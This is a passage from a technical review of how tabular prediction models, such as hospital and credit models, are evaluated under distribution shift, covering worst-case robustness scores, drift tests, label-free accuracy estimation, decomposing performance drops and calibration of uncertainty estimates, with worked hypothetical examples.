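while the label stays the same and the weights must average 1. The stability score is the lowest average cost at which the weighted loss reaches a chosen limit. An infinite $\theta_1$ forbids changes to the inputs and leaves only reweighting, with the KL divergence as its cost. An infinite $\theta_2$ forbids reweighting and leaves only altered inputs.

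When the loss is the error rate, the score depends on how far each correctly classified record is from the nearest input that the model would get wrong. A model therefore scores lower than an equally accurate one if its correctly classified records are mostly closer to such inputs. This answers the objection as long as $\theta_1$ is finite, but the tester then has to decide how a change of one year in age compares with a change of one unit in blood glucose, and how both compare with a change in weight.

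Blanchet and colleagues tested logistic regression and small neural networks on three tasks: predicting income, public health insurance and death from COVID-19. For the networks, they compared ordinary training with two alternatives. Adversarial training, which uses harmful changes to the inputs, gave the best scores when the score put a small penalty on altering inputs. Tilted training, which gives more weight to cases with high losses, did best when reweighting was penalized lightly. Each alternative prepares the network for the same kind of change that the score penalizes lightly, so these results mainly confirm that the score works as designed. They are weaker evidence that it predicts performance in another state or year.

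The limit in the income comparison was also extreme. Blanchet and colleagues set it at an average cross-entropy loss of 3.0, where the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right answers is about 5%. Always answering 50% would give a loss of 0.69. The ranking of models by how well they resist such a large drop in performance may not hold for a moderate drop.

Changing one feature at a time showed that both income models were sensitive to the input that marks a person as American Indian. The network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group it predicted worst. Adversarial training raised that group's accuracy more when it altered only the American Indian input than when it altered all the racial inputs.

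The experiments did not include boosted trees. For networks, the search for harmful inputs follows the gradient of the loss, but a tree ensemble's output is flat almost everywhere, so testers would need another way to find the nearest harmful change.

### Four resilience tests for boosted trees

The PiML toolbox has simpler tests that work for any model. Each test selects part of the test set and measures performance on that part. PiML's *Resilience* page demonstrates the tests on a boosted-tree model for a Taiwanese credit dataset.

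| Test | Cases it selects | Same accuracy for every model with 10% errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-sample | Largest gaps between predicted probability and outcome | Yes |
| Hard-sample | Cases that a separate XGBoost model tends to get wrong | No |
| Outer-sample | Cases farthest from the mean of the training inputs | No |
| Worst-cluster | The group of similar cases with the worst performance | No |

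In the worst-sample test with the usual cutoff of 50%, every wrong answer has a larger gap than every right one. If a model has a 10% error rate, the worst 20% of samples therefore contains all its errors, and accuracy there is always 50%. A score that depends on the size of the errors, such as the Brier score, makes the test informative, although mislabeled samples will then be among the "worst" cases.

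PiML also lets the user hold one feature constant by taking the worst share within each of its bins. This doesn't solve the problem and can mislead. If age is held constant, model E's error rate is 50% in the worst 20% of every age group. Model F's is 100% in the worst 20% of the badly served group and 25% in the worst 20% of each of the others, an average of 40%. Model F now looks more resilient, even though it gets 30% of the badly served group wrong.

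The hard-sample test uses two XGBoost models. The first makes predictions for the test set, and the 30% of cases it predicts worst are labeled "hard". The second learns to recognize hard cases from their inputs and ranks the whole test set by predicted difficulty. Every model under evaluation is then scored on the same top-ranked cases, so models with equal error rates can score differently. In PiML's example, accuracy on the hardest cases was close to 50% when they made up less than about 40% of the test set. But the second model ranks the same cases it learned from, so it may partly memorize which ones the first model got wrong. The test probably also favors networks over boosted trees, which are likely to share XGBoost's mistakes.

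The outer-sample test selects the most unusual inputs without using their labels. Unusual inputs are not always difficult, and performance in the example went up and down as the share selected changed. The result also depends on the units of the features, unless the tester standardizes them first.

PiML's worst-cluster test groups the training data into up to ten clusters of similar cases and reports the cluster with the worst test performance. Choosing the worst of ten makes performance look poor even when no cluster is truly worse than the others. If ten clusters of 200 cases each have a true error rate of 10%, the worst one will show about 13% on average. A tester can avoid this by using half of the test data to choose the cluster and the other half to measure its error rate.

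### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Critics object that the worst case may never happen and that the size of the set is arbitrary. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, show that holding variables constant does not always rule out unrealistic cases. In their example, a model uses the fact that a doctor ordered a test as a sign of disease. In the worst 20% subpopulation, with age and disease held constant, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. This can happen when at least a fifth of healthy patients get the test and at least a fifth of sick patients do not, because the method can then draw the required 20% of each group from those patients alone.

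They propose specifying how the shift happens. If $\eta(A,Y)$ is now the log-odds that a patient of age $A$ and disease status $Y$ gets the test, the shifted log-odds are

$$\eta(A,Y) + \delta_1 Y + \delta_0 (1-Y),$$

where $\delta_1$ applies to sick patients and $\delta_0$ to healthy ones, and the tester limits the size of both. A limit on this scale has a concrete meaning. The difference between the two sepsis hospitals, 11% against 23%, is a change of about 0.88 in the log-odds. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the $\delta$ values, because reweighted estimates become very noisy when a few records get large weights. The result depends on whose tests change and how the model uses them, so it does not reduce to the error rate.

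A high loss in the worst group may also be unavoidable. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups of patients, so it is hard to judge whether a given worst-case loss is bad. Subbaswamy and colleagues dealt with this by scoring qSOFA, a simple bedside checklist, on the same worst-case patients as their sepsis model. The model was significantly more accurate than the checklist in every subpopulation they examined. This comparison is more useful than the worst-case loss alone for deciding whether to adopt a model.

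Namkoong and colleagues answer the second criticism by arguing that people can name an intolerable loss more easily than a plausible divergence. That helps with ranking models, but someone deciding whether to approve a single model must still judge whether 0.64 nats is a large divergence.

Past shifts can help estimate how large future ones might be. Suppose the badly served age group in model F's data has never exceeded 25% of patients in any year. Growth from 20% to 25% is a divergence of 0.007 nats, about a fiftieth of the 0.38 needed to reach 20% errors, and would raise the error rate only from 10% to 11.25%. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses historical data or expert judgement to estimate how likely each feature is to shift, then sets the size of the set and the weight of each feature accordingly when training a model. In its experiments, the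 model still did well when these estimates were imprecise.

Concept shift is harder to estimate because it depends on labels that nobody has yet. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) measured the shift between every pair of sites in two projects that had repeated the same experiments at many sites. On its scale, the shift in the covariates was generally an upper bound for the shift in outcomes given those covariates. If the same held for prediction models, a hospital could estimate a plausible concept shift from unlabeled records. The pattern is an empirical finding from experimental data, though, and it could fail if doctors changed how they define a disease, since that would change the labels but not the inputs.

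Several papers estimate the size of the set from past errors. They mostly deal with decisions under uncertainty, but a tester could use the same approach to set the size for a worst-case evaluation. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) predicts a high quantile of the forecast error from current conditions, so the set grows when forecasts are less reliable. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adjusts the size using only past data, with a target of 90%, and describes this as an empirical tuning rule. Where no such data exist, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests using prior knowledge or trying several sizes to see how conservative the result is.

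*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee. It measures shifts by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A model predicts this distance for each of $T$ past environments, such as hospitals, that were not used to fit it. The method then sorts the $T$ differences between the true and predicted distances from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $\lceil (T+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$. Adding this difference to the prediction for a new environment gives a radius that covers the true distance with probability at least $1-\beta$. The guarantee requires the old and new environments to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely.

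A finite radius with 95% coverage requires at least 19 past environments, so data from only ten hospitals isn't enough. Exchangeability would also fail if a pandemic changed every hospital at once, because no past environment would resemble the new one.

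## Can a drop be predicted before labels arrive, and explained afterwards?

When a model is in use, its inputs are available immediately, but the labels come later. A hospital that predicts whether patients will die within two weeks has to wait two weeks for the labels, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Until then, they can check whether the inputs have changed and try to estimate the model's accuracy. Once the labels arrive, they can measure any drop in accuracy and work out what caused it.

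A hypothetical example makes the methods easier to compare. A model is moved from one hospital to another, where a larger share of patients are older and the model makes more mistakes on older patients than it did at the first hospital.

| | Old hospital, share | Old hospital, errors | New hospital, share | New hospital, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 80% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Older patients | 20% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
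| All patients | 100% | 7% | 100% | 17% |

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numeric feature at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of records with a value of at most $x$. With $n$ old and $m$ new records, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$. This limit is 0.043 for 2,000 records on each side and 0.006 for 100,000. In the larger samples, a change of a fiftieth of a standard deviation in a bell-shaped feature is usually enough for a significant result.

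The population stability index, a standard tool in credit scoring, sorts the values into bins. If bin $b$ holds a share $p_b$ of the old records and $q_b$ of the new ones, the index is

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b},$$

which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. It comes to 0.72 for the two age groups. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, but this rule ignores sample size. With ten bins and 100 records on each side, the index averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

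A table with 50 features needs 50 such tests, and *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes combining them with the Bonferroni correction. Separate tests can still miss a change in how features relate to each other. If height and weight stopped being correlated but each kept the same distribution, no single-feature test would detect the change.

Kernel two-sample tests compare whole records instead. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a similarity score, for example one that is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is

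$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are old records and $z$ and $z'$ are new ones. It is zero when the distributions are the same and, with a suitable kernel, positive otherwise. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles which records count as old and new many times and recomputes the statistic.

A tester can also use half of the data to train a domain classifier, which predicts whether a record is old or new, and measure its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed and the old and new samples are the same size, the expected accuracy is 50%, and a binomial test checks whether the actual accuracy is higher. On 1,000 held-out records, random guessing would exceed 55% accuracy less than once in a thousand tests. In the age example, guessing "new" for every older patient is right 70% of the time.

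*Failing Loudly* (2018) also runs the tests on the model's outputs instead of its inputs, which should reduce alarms about features that hardly affect the predictions.

### Why a significant shift may be harmless and a harmful one invisible

None of these statistics measures a loss of performance. If the share of older patients fell from 20% to 10%, any of the tests would detect the change given enough data, but the error rate would drop from 7% to 6%. If instead the age mix stayed the same and the error rate among older patients rose from 15% to 25%, the overall error rate would rise from 7% to 9%. No test on the inputs could detect that increase, however many records it used, if the input distribution had not changed.

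*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) points out that changes in the inputs often have little effect on performance. Drift statistics also cannot be converted into accuracy, so they don't show how much performance will change or in which direction. A drift alarm is therefore worth investigating, but it is a poor reason to retrain the model.

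### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the old labeled data can provide an actual estimate of the new error. Write $p$ and $q$ for the old and new input densities and $r(x)$ for the expected loss at input $x$. Since $P(Y|X)$ is the same in both settings, so is $r(x)$, and therefore

$$R_Q(f) = \int q(x)\,r(x)\,dx = \int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,L(Y,f(X))\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

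The method weights each old case by its age group's share of the new data divided by that group's share of the old data. The weights are 40/80 = 0.5 for younger patients and 60/20 = 3 for older ones, so the estimated error is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 3 \times 15\% = 11\%$. The true error is 17%. The missing 6 points come from the change in $P(Y|X)$, which the method assumes stays the same.

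Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. With 2,000 labeled patients from the old hospital, the weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to 4,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000.

The effective sample size falls much further when the two distributions barely overlap. If the mean of a single normally distributed feature shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, the average squared weight is $e^{\delta^2}$, and the effective sample size is about $n e^{-\delta^2}$.

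| Shift, standard deviations | Effective size of 2,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,558 |
| 1 | 736 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | less than 1 |

Many small shifts add up in the same way. If 20 independent features each move by half a standard deviation, 2,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 13. The effective size computed from a real sample is never below 1, and it can be high even when the old data contain none of the cases that matter. The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1 and will be much lower if cases common in the new data are absent from the old data.

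In practice nobody knows $p$ and $q$. The usual solution is to train a domain classifier and convert its estimated probability $\pi(x)$ that a record is new into a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}} \cdot \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}.$$

With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a probability of 0.999 gives 999, so tiny errors in the classifier's probabilities can dominate the result.

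### Evidence from XGBoost models

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating this ratio. It sorts each feature, and the model's prediction, into ten bins. It then reweights the old data to have the same share in each bin as the new data, using the weights closest to equal in KL divergence that achieve this. The weight on record $i$ has the form $\lambda_i \propto \exp(\xi^\top \Phi(x_i))$, where $\Phi(x_i)$ marks the bins that the record falls into and $\xi$ contains one number per bin.

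They tested the method on XGBoost models, measuring error as the average gap between the predicted probability and the label. They first created 292 shifts by splitting three tabular datasets on one feature at a time. Where the shift raised the error by up to 10.6 points, estimates based on a domain classifier's weights were off by 2.8 points on average, compared with 1.4 for the new method. Both methods detected about 76% of the harmful shifts, but the domain classifier raised false alarms for 17% of the harmless ones, compared with 6% for the new method. When the researchers also changed the label frequencies, the domain classifier's estimates were off by 10 to 25 points, and the new method's by 3 to 6.

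They also used census data from different US states and years. On shifts that raised the error by 24 to 34 points, the domain classifier's estimate was off by 16.7 points and the new method's by 5.5. The new method detected 98% of these shifts without a false alarm, but false alarms were impossible because every shift raised the error by more than 4 points and so counted as harmful. A program that always raised the alarm would have scored 100%. These increases in error were also far larger than the regional gaps in TableShift, although those were gaps in accuracy.

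### Estimating accuracy from the model's own outputs

A classifier's probabilities can also be used to estimate its accuracy on new data. The simplest method uses the average confidence, which is the average probability the model assigns to its chosen class. If this is 90% on the new data, the estimated accuracy is 90%. The estimate is correct if the probabilities are calibrated on the new data, but networks are often overconfident. A variant called difference of confidences starts from the accuracy on old data and subtracts the fall in average confidence between the old and new data. This cancels the overconfidence if it is equally large on both.

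Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, fit a threshold instead. They choose the value $t$ for which the share of old labeled cases with confidence above $t$ equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The estimate for the new data is the share of new cases above the same threshold:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s(x_i) > t\},$$

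where $s$ is the confidence or a related score. Suppose a model is right on 90% of old cases, and 90% of them have a confidence above 0.62. If only 78% of new cases exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The threshold need not separate right answers from wrong ones, since only the totals have to match.

Agreement between models is another source of evidence, because nobody needs labels to count how often two models give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line across networks, ID and OOD agreement between pairs of networks lie on nearly the same line. They fit

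$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + b$$

and apply $a$ and $b$ to a model's ID accuracy. On satellite images from later years, the agreement line had $a = 0.954$ and $b = -0.121$. A network with 70% ID accuracy would get an estimate of 64.8%, while the true accuracy line gives 63.2%. A refined version also uses the model's own agreement with each of the others on the new data.

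The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, in Baek and colleagues' tests on networks. The last column is for the refined version.

| New data | Average confidence | Fitted threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife at new camera sites | 4.5 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
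| Tumour tissue from a new hospital | 13.3 | 11.9 | 5.5 |

The agreement method may be inaccurate when agreement does not follow a clear line, which a tester can check without labels. This happened on the wildlife and tumour images, where the method was about 5 points off. The method needs at least three models. These can be saved versions from a single training run, but the errors are then somewhat larger.

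Most methods predict accuracy poorly on new kinds of cases. Garg and colleagues trained networks on broad categories, such as a type of animal, and tested them on subtypes that were not in the training data. Depending on the dataset, the threshold method's predictions were off by an average of 7 to 18 points, and those based on average confidence were off by 22 to 30.

### What newer evaluations found

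*ALSA* (2025) repeated some of these comparisons. On CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set, average confidence was off by 4.8 points and the threshold was off by 1.3, close to the 4.5 and 1.2 that Baek and colleagues had found. One version of ALSA's method cut the error on CIFAR-10.2 to 0.6 points, but on corrupted images it was off by 5.1 points, compared with 2.3 for the threshold.

Rare classes remain a serious problem for these methods. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated them on 197 shifts, using networks trained on data in which some classes were far more common than others. The tests included skin-lesion images from seven other collections. The average error was 10.4 points for difference of confidences and 4.4 for the fitted threshold. Recalibrating the probabilities and fitting a separate threshold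 for each predicted class reduced this to 2.9. But when the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the existing methods were off by 27 points on average, and the class-specific versions were still off by 22.

In simulations with binary classifiers under covariate shift, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, though the ranking depended heavily on the case (*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*). Białek and colleagues (2025) combine confidence with importance weighting in a method called PAPE. They use the weights to recalibrate the model's probabilities for the new mix of inputs, then compute the expected accuracy from them. In tests on more than 900 combinations of models and US census datasets, PAPE gave better estimates than the alternatives.

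*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that most estimators rely entirely on the model under evaluation, whose outputs become less reliable under shift. Its method adds a general-purpose foundation model as a second source of evidence. This may help with photographs, but a foundation model provides little information about a hospital's local coding habits if its training data did not include them.

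There is less evidence for boosted trees. Baek and colleagues found that the lines for agreement and accuracy match only for networks. For random forests and AdaBoost, an older boosting method, the slopes and offsets differed, so the agreement line would give the wrong accuracy. Their comparison of model families did not include gradient-boosted trees. Confidence-based methods work with any classifier that outputs probabilities, but trees' predictions are constant beyond their outermost thresholds, so shifts within that region leave the estimate unchanged even if accuracy changes.

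### Two worlds that look the same without labels

Even the best algorithm needs assumptions to predict a drop in accuracy before labels arrive. Suppose half the patients at one hospital are ill, and 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones have a fever. A model that predicts illness whenever a patient has a fever is right in 80% of cases there. At a new hospital, 36% of patients have a fever, compared with 60% at the first.

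Under covariate shift, a patient with a fever still has a 75% chance of being ill, and a patient without one still has an 87.5% chance of being healthy. Accuracy is then $0.36 \times 75\% + 0.64 \times 87.5\% = 83\%$. Under label shift, the share of ill patients $\rho$ must satisfy $0.9\rho + 0.3(1-\rho) = 0.36$, so $\rho$ is 10%. Accuracy is then $0.1 \times 90\% + 0.9 \times 70\% = 72\%$. The unlabeled records are the same in both cases, but accuracy rises by 3 points under covariate shift and falls by 8 under label shift. If $P(Y|X)$ can change in any way, every accuracy from 0 to 100% is consistent with the unlabeled records.

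Garg and colleagues proved that, even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution and the new inputs, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data can be identified only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible $P(Y|X)$ for that data. Therefore, no method can work for every kind of shift, and each one depends on an assumption that cannot be fully checked with unlabeled data.

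| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting, PAPE | $P(Y|X)$ has not changed, and the old data include every kind of new case |
| Label-shift correction | $P(X|Y)$ has not changed |
| Average confidence | Average confidence equals accuracy on the new data |
| Difference of confidences | The model is as overconfident on new data as on old |
| Fitted threshold | The share of new cases above the old threshold equals the new accuracy |
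| Agreement | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement |
| Entropic projection | One model could do well in both settings, and the bins capture where models disagree |

In a talk on PAPE, Kivimäki (2025) gives the two conditions in the first row as the method's limits. In a small theoretical example, Garg and colleagues show that the threshold method is exact when only the strength of a spurious correlation changes. Its assumption fails, and it overestimates accuracy, when the reliable feature's values no longer extend as far from the boundary between the classes.

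Some methods make weaker assumptions, but their estimates still depend on those assumptions holding. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to shift together, provided that the distribution of the remaining features given those labels and features stays the same. When Amoukou and colleagues tested two versions of this method on the census shifts of 24 to 34 points, the estimates were off by 16 and 19 points.

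Collecting a few labels can help more than improving the estimator. If a hospital determines the true outcome for 200 randomly chosen new patients, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time will be off by about 2.3 points on average. This error is similar to the threshold method's on the easier benchmarks, and it stays about the same under concept shift. A sample of this size would also distinguish 83% from 72% in the fever example. The estimators are most useful when labels are slow or expensive to obtain, and for deciding when to collect them.

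### Splitting a drop into its causes

Once the new labels arrive, the hospital can measure its 10-point rise in errors directly and look for its causes by changing one factor at a time. Switching to the new age mix first raises the error rate from 7% to 11%, and updating the error rates within each age group then raises it to 17%. This attributes 4 points to the inputs and 6 to the relation between inputs and labels. In the reverse order, the changed relation raises the error rate from 7% to 9%, and the new age mix adds the other 8 points. The amount attributed to the relation, 6 points or 2, therefore depends on which factor is changed first.

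The split depends on the order because the relation worsened only for older patients, so the effect of that change depends on how many of them there are. Changing the mix first is also a problem if the new data include patients unlike any in the old data, because it requires the old error rate for those patients.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two relations only on inputs that both settings share. They define a shared input distribution with density

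$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high only where both $p$ and $q$ are high. With $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ for the expected loss at $x$ in the old and new settings, the change in loss is

$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{old to shared inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{shared to new inputs}}.$$

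The formula gives $0.8 \times 0.4/1.2 = 0.267$ for younger patients and $0.2 \times 0.6/0.8 = 0.15$ for older patients. Rescaled to add up to 1, these shares are 64% and 36%.

| Step | Error afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the old hospital | 7.0% | |
| Move to the shared age mix | 8.6% | +1.6 |
| Change the relation | 12.2% | +3.6 |
| Move to the new age mix | 17.0% | +4.8 |

The inputs account for 6.4 points and the relation for 3.6. This split is one reasonable convention, since the result depends on the patient mix used for the comparison. The relation term is 10 points times the share of older patients in that mix, which gives 2 points with the old mix, 6 with the new mix and 3.6 with the shared mix. A different shared distribution, proportional to the smaller of $p$ and $q$, gives 3.3. Cai and colleagues report that their overall conclusions changed little between such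 choices, but caution that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

The method estimates the terms by training a domain classifier and reweighting both datasets towards the shared distribution. With equally large samples, an old record gets the weight $\pi(x)$ and a new one $1-\pi(x)$. These weights never exceed 1, unlike importance weights, which can become very large. The effective sample size still falls if few records resemble those from the other hospital. Bootstrap intervals show how precise the estimates are.

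The three terms suggest different remedies, which Cai and colleagues tried on census data with a model that predicts employment. When people aged 25 or under were overrepresented in the training data, much of the drop in performance came from the step to shared inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody older than 25, most of the drop came from the step to new inputs, and training on new data from people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

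A large relation term can result from a missing input variable rather than a change in the world. A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to the relation. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. When they added it as an input and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Because they knew the cause in advance, this is more a check of the method than a realistic diagnosis. Still, an analyst who sees a large relation term should look for a missing variable before paying for thousands of new labels.

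The decomposition can also show why an attempted fix fails. Cai and colleagues applied it to DANN, a training method that makes a network's internal features look alike in old and new data, with satellite images from later years as the new data. DANN reduced the loss from shifted features, as intended, but the relation between those features and the labels became much less stable. The network was no more accurate on the new images than one trained normally.

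## Do uncertainty estimates stay reliable under shift and noise?

A model that loses accuracy under shift can still be safe to use if its stated uncertainty rises with its errors. For example, a doctor who sees a predicted risk of 55% can order another test, but has no reason to if the model wrongly predicts 99%. Studies of networks and boosted trees show that predicted probabilities and intervals usually become overconfident as data move away from the training distribution, although they often still help separate easy cases from difficult ones.

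### Calibration error, Brier score and log loss

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of cases $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|.$$

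The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. In a two-class problem, with $c_i$ for the confidence and $a_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they are

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - a_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[a_i \ln c_i + (1-a_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big].$$

Suppose a hypothetical model uses only two levels of confidence and classifies 1,000 patients before a shift and 1,000 after it.

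| | Before: patients | Before: right | After: patients | After: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence | 600 | 95% | 500 | 85% |
| 70% confidence | 400 | 70% | 500 | 50% |

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 67.5% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 82.5% |
| ECE, points | 0 | 15 |
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.214 |
| Log loss | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Accuracy fell by 17.5 points, but confidence fell by only 2.5. After the shift, the probabilities are not much better than predicting 50% for every case, which would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. The Brier score rose by 0.101. Most of that increase (0.076) came from the cases being harder to predict, which adjusting the probabilities can't fix. The other 0.025 came from miscalibration, measured as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

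Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model can get a perfect ECE by predicting the overall frequency for every case, even though such predictions are useless for telling patients apart. The Brier score and log loss avoid this because they are proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probability has the best expected score. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence has a log loss of 6.9, three times that of one at 90%, while its Brier penalty is only about a quarter higher. ECE also needs plenty of data. With ten cases in a bin and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces a gap of about 10 points, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

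### Noisy outcomes and lack of data

A predicted probability of 50% can mean that both outcomes are equally likely, or that the training data contained no similar cases. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, call these data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty; other papers call them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce knowledge uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

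A single probability can't separate the two, but several models trained on the same task can. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. If $\bar p$ is the average of the $M$ models' predictions $p^{(m)}$, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\Big[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)\Big]}_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

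If two models both give a patient a 50% risk, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it data uncertainty. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average risk and the total uncertainty are the same, but 0.64 nats come from disagreement between the models. For a numeric prediction, the total variance is likewise the average of the models' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means.

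The split is only as good as the models' disagreement. If every model makes the same mistake, knowledge uncertainty is zero.

### Dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes the same input through the network many times (128 in Ovadia and colleagues' image tests) and averages the predictions. The spread of the predictions across passes estimates knowledge uncertainty.

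A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. This multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

They compared both with temperature scaling, which needs less computation and divides a network's scores by a constant before the softmax. Developers choose the constant using held-out ID data. Scaling never changes the chosen class, but a constant above 1 lowers the confidence. The next table shows the ECE in points. For the two photograph datasets, it gives the median and upper quartile over 80 combinations of corruption and severity. For online advertisements, a tabular task, they replaced categories with random ones at increasing rates.

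| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

Temperature scaling helped on photographs, though much less under strong corruption, and on the advertisements it was worse than no scaling. Ensembles were clearly the best choice for photographs. On the advertisements they had the best median Brier score but no advantage in ECE.

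### What newer studies find

These results come from older networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, studied image networks with much heavier pretraining, such as ConvNeXt and EVA, and found them underconfident rather than overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an ECE of 9.4 points. On a re-collected test set, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for older ones.

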